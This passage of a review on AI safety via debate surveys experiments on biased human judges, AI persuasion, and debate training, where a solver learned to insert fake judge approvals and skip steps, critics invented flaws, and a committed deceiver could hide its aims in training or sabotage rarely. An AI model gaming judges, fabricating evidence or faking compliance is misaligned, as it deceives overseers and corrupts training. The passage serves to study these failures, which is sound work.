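Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran an experiment of this kind with four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. Each debater spoke three times, to describe the events, make the accusation and answer the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. The judges read only the debate.

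The researchers first produced an ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four devices:

- *Anchoring*: the debater keeps returning to its first reason and asks whether anything the opponent has said outweighs it.
- *Fallacies*: the debater reasons badly from the facts, for example by insisting that only two explanations are possible.
- *Jargon*: the debater puts ordinary facts into legal or forensic language, so that a witness's slip about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
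- *Length*: the debater speaks for longer and adds a second reason.

There were two versions of each device for each side, which made 64 rewritten debates and four ordinary ones. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers excluded people who had read too fast or could not say what the story was about, which left 369 participants.

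On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The table shows the shift for each device.

| Device | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each one, so the experiment could easily have missed effects of this size. The experiment is good evidence that the devices, taken as a group, moved people, but it can't show which ones did.

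The first speaker won 66.9% of the debates in which it used a device and 49.7% of those in which its opponent did. The average, 8.6 points, is half of that gap. Moving a device from one side to the other therefore changed about one verdict in six.

The first speaker won 70.8% of the ordinary debates, so it seems to have gained nothing from using a device, while the second speaker gained 21 points. But only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the 70.8% may be too high by chance.

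### How much of the shift was style?

The evidence that style alone moved the judges is weaker than the headline result suggests. Two of the devices changed more than the wording. The longer speeches contained new facts, which the other side never answered because the researchers left its speeches unchanged. Anchoring changed which points the debater repeated. Jargon and fallacies kept the same facts, although a fallacy changes the reasoning as well as the style. If we treat these last two estimates as independent, their average is about 7 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 15.

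The speeches were also fixed, so no opponent could object to a device. A real opponent could point out that a third explanation exists, or restate the jargon in plain English. Nobody has tested how much of the shift would remain after such replies.

The researchers also tested each rewritten debate on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the device and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from devices that had already worked on an AI judge. A debater who used jargon without testing it first would probably gain less, but the experiment can't show how much less because no people judged the rejected versions. The selected debates may be more relevant to AI training, since training also reinforces arguments that win.

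The judges did little better than guess, choosing the true answer in 51.4% of the ordinary debates and 51.5% of the rewritten ones. Accuracy barely changed because each stylistic device helped the true side as often as the false one. But when the arguments leave a judge this unsure, a small difference in style can decide the verdict. A judge with clearer evidence might be harder to sway.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they interpret as a preference for the first speaker. However, the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because the latter two stories were harder. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which used an AI judge, the second speaker had the advantage.

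### What the judges relied on

Some judges explained their verdicts, and the researchers sorted 242 of these explanations by the main reason given. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Of the 129 correct verdicts with an explanation, 43 rested mainly on physical evidence.

Relying on physical evidence may not be useful advice for judges in general, because much of the difference comes from one clue. In "The Diamond Necklace", the thief wore pointed heels that left dents in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence in this story were right 29 times out of 34, and the others were right 4 times out of 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 63% of the time, against 76% for the rest.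 In the two hardest stories combined, only three explanations relied on physical evidence.

Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices either. In the rewritten debates, judges who relied on it chose the side using a device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave an explanation.

Recognising a device may not protect a judge from it. The 88 participants who later identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. But they identified the biased side after giving their verdict, and people may call a side biased because they have already rejected it. They were also no more accurate than the others about the culprit. Participants were generally poor at noticing devices, with 55% reporting biased argument in the rewritten debates and 49% reporting it in the ordinary ones, which contained none.

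### AI judges and a forceful falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied a similar question using five small open models. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, a second argued forcefully for a false answer, and a third chose between them. Neither side could reply to the other.

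Agarwal and Khanna wanted confident mistakes to count for more than hesitant ones. They asked the judge to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and also calculated how strongly the model favoured its chosen answer over the alternative. Multiplying the two gives a weight for each verdict:

confidence-weighted error rate = total weight of wrong verdicts ÷ total weight of all verdicts.

In their example, the judge picks the false answer with a confidence of 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and the second measure is 0.92, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. If the same judge also gets three questions right, each with a weight of 0.5, its ordinary error rate is 25%, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 0.736 ÷ (0.736 + 1.5), or about 33%.

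The judges often chose the false answer with high confidence. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may leave out what a judge needs to tell them apart, while long ones give more room for rhetoric.

The experiment can't show that the forceful style caused the errors, because the false side always argued forcefully and the true side always argued neutrally. A judge already inclined to answer that sharks never get cancer might choose that answer whatever style each side used. To isolate the effect of style, the experiment would also need to test neutral arguments for the false answer and forceful arguments for the true one.

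Other researchers have changed the style while keeping the content fixed. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases to incorrect mathematics solutions, and AI graders scored the same solutions up to 8% higher. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded answers with harmless filler. Their measure of the resulting bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the stronger ones.

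AI judges may also favor some styles more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose formatted text over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. The human figure comes from only two people and 30 pairs of texts.

### Does persuasiveness come at the cost of accuracy?

Much larger studies have measured how AI persuades people when nobody argues back. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers used another model to check 466,769 of the persuading models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

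The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to use moral appeals moved opinions less than the plain one.

However, the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When instructed to provide facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. People therefore received more true claims but also many more false ones.

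Some training methods involved the same trade-off. In one, a second model predicted which of several replies would persuade best, and the chatbot sent that one. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

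These results suggest that factual-sounding claims persuade people more than rhetoric does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI also persuaded voters with facts and evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes follow-up work in which a chatbot could no longer talk people out of conspiracy theories when it was told not to use counterevidence.

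The number of claims may also explain why AI can beat skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

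Listeners in the 2026 study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

These studies had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They indicate what a debater might do to win and give little reason to expect judges to filter out false claims unaided, but they can't show how many of those claims an opponent would expose. Most of the issues were also matters of political opinion, where changing one's mind isn't necessarily a mistake.

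In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition. An opponent with the same number of words would have to find each falsehood and explain what was wrong with it, which usually takes longer than stating it. A strict word limit would reduce the problem by leaving both sides room for fewer claims.

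### When both sides use the same devices

Supporters of debate can reply that the honest side may use jargon and long speeches too. If both sides gain equally from them, the effects should cancel and the evidence should decide. Whether the effects cancel depends on how the judge combines evidence and style.

Suppose the evidence gives the true side an average lead of *m*, and the judge's own errors have a standard deviation of 1. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides' gains from style. If the errors and this difference are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, then

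accuracy = Φ(*m* ÷ √(1 + *t*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *m* at 0.84 and identical gains from style, *t* is zero and the judge is right 80% of the time. If *t* is 1, accuracy falls to about 72%, even though neither side gains more on average. Style has become a source of luck, and luck hurts the side with the better evidence.

Accuracy also falls if style displaces evidence. Under a word limit, every sentence of jargon replaces one that could have reported a fact. If this halves the lead that the evidence gives the true side, the judge is right only 66% of the time, even when both sides gain equally from style.

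Some rhetorical devices may help one side more than the other. An honest debater may refuse to use a fallacy, or may gain less from skilful argument because the truth is already persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that human advisers without an opponent persuaded people 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one. AI advisers persuaded people 78% of the time with a true answer and 63% with a false one. The AI's advantage was larger for false answers, although this difference could be due to chance.

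If only the dishonest side uses a device, the judge's accuracy could fall considerably. In the detective debates, using a device multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. At that rate, a judge who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right 73% of the time, because the odds in favour of the truth would fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1.

A judge can also lose a useful clue when true and false answers share the same style. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that AI judges assessing answers to questions about images tend to favour the more informative one. In the original data, this preference was misleading in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the preference was misleading in half the cases, accuracy fell to just above chance. Detail had been a fair guide only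 because better answers tended to have more of it, so it would not help a judge if false answers were equally detailed.

The best evidence for the reply is still Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But those debaters had verified quotations, so part of the added persuasiveness probably came from better evidence. The detective debates can't settle this because Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a device in the same debate.

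## Does training experts to win make them truthful or better at fooling the judge?

Most of the AI debaters described so far were ordinary language models instructed to persuade. Training goes further because it changes the model itself. The model learns to repeat whatever wins, including tricks nobody would have thought to ask for.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times, a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored well. A mistaken score affects training as much as a correct one.

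A model can sometimes raise its reward faster by exploiting the judge's mistakes than by solving more problems. Suppose it solves 70% of its problems, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the model learns a style that gets 80% of its wrong answers accepted, the average rises by 0.15 without any improvement in its mathematics. To gain as much by being right, it would have to solve 95% of the problems, because solving one it would have got wrong raises the expected reward for that problem by only 0.6.

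### Training on approval, with no opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training can make models better at fooling human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about QuALITY passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

Having people rate every attempt would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes for human approval. For the reading questions, a second model predicted what people would approve of. One version of it was trained on verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming tasks, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests. People then evaluated the models'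 work from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted verdicts on reading arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Predicted general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of a program | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

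Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. When it defended a wrong answer to a reading question, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The model trained on programming wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to spot.

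When the researchers instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The evaluators also had nobody to point out the invented evidence.

### Training debaters on assigned answers

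Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama3-8B, against an opponent. They first taught it to imitate existing debates, then had it debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not see. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side of the same debate. Each speech's score was the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate, and training made the model favour the higher-scoring speech more strongly when the gap in scores was larger.

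An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts to make its confidence more realistic.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although the debaters never learned which answers were true. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. According to Arnesen and colleagues, earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

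This was good news about the judge, but it showed little about whether the debaters had become more truthful. The researchers assigned the answers, so half the speeches defended a falsehood, and training rewarded debaters for defending it convincingly. An experiment can test whether training favours the truth only if it lets the expert choose its answer.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

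In mathematics experiments published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained an expert model to win debates. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The expert was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems by itself and did not change during training. The expert's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

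One model plays both solver and critic. The judge casts eight votes, only on whether the solver's final answer is right. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. Each role has reasoning that the other role and the judge cannot see. To train a turn, the software keeps the earlier turns fixed, generates several versions of that turn and plays each one through to a verdict. The solver learns which solutions survive criticism, and the critic learns which criticisms turn the judge against a particular solution.

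The researchers compared this with a solver that faced the judge alone and one rewarded according to an answer key. Only the last used the correct answers in training. The table shows the highest accuracy each solver reached on problems outside its training set.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. Adding the critic recovered this share of the gap:

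(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The percentage is less precise than it looks, because the researchers trained only one model with the answer key. It would have been 37% if that model had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The evidence that the critic raised the peak at all is stronger. Kenton and colleagues pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and calculated a 99.87% probability that the critic's peak was higher. They acknowledge that this probability is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

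The results after the peak matter more. The lone solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off. Stopping the lone solver's training at its best point would require an answer key, which a developer who needs a judge doesn't have.

The solver with a critic changed less per training step than the lone solver, which makes the two harder to compare. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the solver. By any given step, the solver with a critic may therefore have had less opportunity to learn tricks. The fairest comparison would be with a lone solver trained just as slowly. Still, accuracy with a critic stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and then held steady. If slow training were the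 whole explanation, accuracy should have declined somewhat after that point.

### Measuring a judge who says yes too often

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. It compares the judge's verdicts with the truth and runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, through 0, when the verdicts carry no information, to 1, when every verdict is right. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. Then

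correlation = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones is 84% accurate, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness is 0.61. Now suppose the solver learns to persuade the judge regardless of whether its solutions are right, and the judge then accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96. Accuracy falls only to 72%, but the correlation drops to 0.20, which shows that the judge has almost stopped telling right from wrong. Accuracy partly hides this because most of the solutions are right.

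In the experiments, the correlation fell steadily when the solver was alone and stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic.

### What the lone solver learned

The lone solver learned to insert fake comments into its solutions, in which the judge or the critic it had been told to expect appeared to have already approved them. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also wrote with great authority, skipped difficult steps and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed.

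In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first, and it answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it after typing some of the others. The judge accepted the solver's solution, which also included the claim that "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, but this run had no critic.

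The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. Since the judge never changed, the solver must have learned to write in a way that made the judge check less.

Such a trick works on almost any problem, unlike a mathematical method. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the model with the answer key did much better on familiar problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the model that had to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, so learning to exploit them generalises more easily than learning mathematics. If they are right, training on a small number of problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on all the rest.

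### What the critic learned

Some of the critic's objections were good. In one debate, the solver calculated a minimum by assuming that a sum could reach the bottom of its range. The critic replied that no three positive numbers produce that value. The judge checked the algebra at length and ruled against the solver.

The critic objected even when a solution was correct. It claimed that one correct solution about logarithms contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the steps and rejected the claim. The critic also complained about ambiguous wording, such as a problem not specifying whether numbers were real or complex. These complaints occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

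Untrained critics tend to make the opposite mistake. Elasky and colleagues found that their critic erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, and much less by inventing faults. Training that rewards a critic for every rejection stops it from approving too readily, but makes it reject too readily instead.

The harm done by the hostility depends on the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could no longer solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, which easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying errors.

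Letting the solver reply raised this judge's accuracy nearly to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a single critique, even though the replies were full of capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. The extra turn made no difference with the ordinary judge. A rebuttal therefore seems most useful when the critic is bluffing and the judge cannot check the bluff alone, which may be why rebuttals added so little in earlier experiments, where the critics were untrained and more honest.

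### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in their online account that the solver's accuracy also collapsed. The detective debates suggested that people may favour length too.

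If the critic always wins, the solver gets no reward whether its solution is right or wrong, so training can't teach it to produce right solutions.

In each run, the researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the original solution. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held steady.

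Kenton and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the order of play. The critic reads the solution and can tailor its attack to it, while the solver has to write a solution that can withstand any attack. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

In 100 words, a critic can point to a wrong step in a competition problem, but it may not have room to explain a subtle error to a judge who needs the background. The critic can reason privately at any length, so it may find an error that it cannot explain within the limit. This problem would probably be worse for a long research report than for a page of algebra.

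### A critic that took over

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training.

That team used a smaller open model and easier mathematics. Its critic came to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language. When the critic spoke twice, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. These results came from a single set of runs, and the team treated them as preliminary.

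The solver could improve while its judge got worse because it needs only a judge who is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. A judge that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones is far too harsh, but turning a wrong answer into a right one still adds 0.2 to the average reward. Improvement stops when the two rates become equal, as they presumably did in the runs without a word limit.

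### Selecting answers instead of training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training any models. It used best-of-*n* selection, which Khan and colleagues had used to make debaters more persuasive. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker open model judged the results. This cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

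The method scores each solution by how well it survives criticism. Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right before any criticism and 20% after the most damaging critique, while solution B goes from 70% to 60%. The method picks B, even though the judge favored A before the criticism. The researchers can vary the selection pressure on the solver and the critic separately by changing how many solutions and how many critiques they select from.

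On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's first impression made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques produced no detectable further improvement. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. A follow-up analysis suggested that extra critiques helped mainly when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them, which reduces noise. Using them to find the harshest attack added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

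Even a winning critique could be partly false. One program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique tried a tree with a centre and two branches, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the program's answer of 6 was right. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4 and concluded that the program was wrong. It won, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. That verdict was right, but the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first branch, and each two-step trip after that has an even chance of reaching the other, which adds four steps on average.

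### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from the other team's mainly because the two teams used different problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited how long the model could reason. Easy problems do encourage a critic to bluff by objecting to correct solutions. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of its debates, compared with 25% if 75% of solutions are correct.

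But hard problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton's critic took over on them when it had no word limit. The word limit is the better-supported explanation. Kenton's critics could write at most 150 words, while the other team's could write several hundred. The judge's strength probably mattered too, since both teams found weaker judges easier to hack.

The other team blamed its rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton's main experiment had both features too. They may explain why critics have an incentive to bluff, but they don't explain why bluffing succeeded in the other team's experiment and mostly failed in Kenton's.

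Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, an ordinary critic worked as well as a carefully selected one. In Kenton's runs, a solver trained against a critic that never changed did no better than a solver with no critic. Both findings could be right. Best-of-*n* picks the best of a few answers to one question, so the solver cannot carry a trick from one question to the next, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Over a long training run, a solver can learn what a fixed critic misses, just as it can with a fixed judge, but a critic that trains alongside the solver can adapt. Neither finding is firm, since Arcadia Alignment's comes from 28 questions and Kenton's from preliminary runs.

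### Was winning truthful?

Training to win produced a more truthful solver with a critic than without one. The solver trained with a critic reached the right answer more often and did not develop the impersonations that the lone solver did. The improvement was in its final answers, the only thing the judge's verdict depended on. It still took unjustified shortcuts, and at its best it got about a quarter of new problems wrong.

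Training to win did not make the critic consistently truthful. It told the truth when it had found a real error and bluffed when it had not, as one would expect of an interested expert. Lack of ability does not seem to be the reason. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either way, a critic with the right answer could not easily convince the judge of it, so the training gave the critic little incentive to rely on the truth.

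Kenton and colleagues do not regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the facts. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so users never see the critic's lies.

This defence would be stronger if the solver and the critic were separate models. In these experiments one model played both roles, and its training rewarded bluffs as well as careful solutions. Kenton and colleagues themselves warn that a system rewarded for cutting corners in training may become generally willing to do so. Their warning is about the solver's work, but the critic's fabrications were rewarded in the same way, and a developer who releases the solver also releases the critic.

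## What changes when an expert sets out to deceive?

The critic in the mathematics experiments lied or told the truth depending on which won more votes. An expert that tries to mislead the judge is a different problem. Researchers have imitated such an expert in several ways, but most of the imitations are milder than a real one would be.

### Three kinds of deceiver

An *assigned advocate* tries to win the debate for whichever answer the experimenter gives it, and it argues as hard for a true answer as for a false one. Nearly all the debaters described so far, human and AI, were assigned advocates.

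An *instructed deceiver* is told to bring about a false verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of deceiver in 2026, using models whose only reason to mislead was an instruction in their prompt.

A *committed deceiver* wants the false verdict for its own sake, because its training has somehow given it that goal. None of these debate experiments tests one. Kenton and colleagues leave that test to future work, and point to a 2024 experiment in which models that researchers had trained to deceive remained deceptive after later safety training. The nearest human equivalent is the adviser whom Boudreau and McCubbins paid to deceive the group.

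An expert can argue for the right answer and still lie. In one debate run by Michael and colleagues, the debater with the right answer lied about the story, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Exposing lies therefore doesn't always lead a judge to the truth. An expert determined to deceive could lose this way on purpose, by defending the right answer with a lie it expects the opponent to expose.

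### Liars who give themselves away

Language models often argue poorly for a false answer. They admit or hint that the other side is right, so the judge needs no skill to reach the correct verdict.

Debate looks better than it is when the debater on the false side gives itself away. Suppose this happens in 40% of debates, and the judge is always right in those debates and right 65% of the time in the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%, but the same judge would score 65% against a debater that never did this. Consultancy scores are inflated too, because half the consultants defend false answers and can give themselves away too. Debate's lead over consultancy may therefore be less distorted than either score.

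The same habit may explain part of the advantage that Khan and colleagues found for debaters with the right answer. They took it as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying. But their models had received training that discourages deception, and lying might be easier for a model without such training. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues expected debaters trained to be truthful to drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required each side to keep to its own general claim.

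The habit is easy to break. A project for a 2024 course on AI safety tried to repeat Khan's experiment with abstract algebra questions, and GPT-4 revealed its deception by default, even when told to stick to its assigned answer. The author then split the task into four prompts. GPT-4 first answered the question as well as it could, then listed mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, then chose one and described it in detail, and finally wrote out the whole faulty solution in the style of a confident student. The giveaways almost disappeared. The author did not test this method in a debate, so the project doesn't show how much accuracy would fall without the giveaways.

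### Reward against instruction

Kenton and colleagues gave similar advice in the runs where they told players to mislead. They told the solver to reach a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. In its prompt, they suggested that it solve the problem correctly in private, then plant a single subtle error, such as a wrong sign, that would change the result. They allowed the critic to lie and told it to defend wrong solutions and condemn right ones.

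With the ordinary judge, the researchers told the solver to mislead, both when it worked alone and when it faced an ordinary critic. With the weakened judge, they also ran debates in which both players were told to mislead. They don't describe any run in which only the critic was told to mislead.

The solver had been ordered to give wrong answers, so its accuracy started much lower than usual. Its early deception was clumsy. It jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and sometimes revealed the plan, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as in the matching runs without the order, and by then its solutions looked like those of a solver that had never received the order. With the weakened judge, the lone solver seems to have spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the order before it began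 to exploit the judge as other lone solvers did, though more slowly.

Training did not make the critic honest. At first it was vague, quibbled about the wording of problems, and often missed obvious errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. These concessions are hard to interpret, because a critic instructed to defend wrong solutions is supposed to concede to them. Later it invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the weakened judge believed it. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than in ordinary debates with the same judge, although the solver's accuracy rose about as much.

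The rewards explain both outcomes. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A solver that obeys the order to mislead earns 0.3 on average, while one that ignores it and solves the problem earns 0.9. Each time the solver answers honestly, training makes it more likely to do so again. The critic's order conflicted with its reward only when the solution was wrong. When the solution was right, inventing a flaw satisfied the order and also won votes, so training reinforced the invention. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training overrides an instruction to mislead, which is a fair description of the solver but not of the critic.

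The paper calls its experiment a relatively mild stress test, and the results provide little evidence about how a committed deceiver would behave. An instruction in a prompt gives a model no stake in the result, so a slightly better reward is enough to outweigh the instruction. A system with its own reasons for wanting false verdicts could solve problems correctly throughout training to avoid correction, then start lying when the verdicts mattered. Its accuracy during training would follow the same curve as that of a solver that had really stopped lying.

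Training also acts only on what a model tries. The instructed solver sometimes produced correct answers, and their higher reward pushed it to produce more of them. If a deceiver never submitted its best work on some kind of problem, training would have no such work to reinforce. Rare lies would also lower its reward very little. If it sabotaged one task in a thousand, its average reward would fall by at most 0.001, even if the judge caught every case.

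### Deception without an opponent

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how well a persuader who is willing to lie can mislead people when no opponent rebuts the lies. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions, which included trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer.

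Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The persuaders resembled assigned advocates, except that they knew for certain when they were arguing for a false answer.

| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when steered to the truth | Accuracy when steered to the falsehood | Average of the two |
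|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

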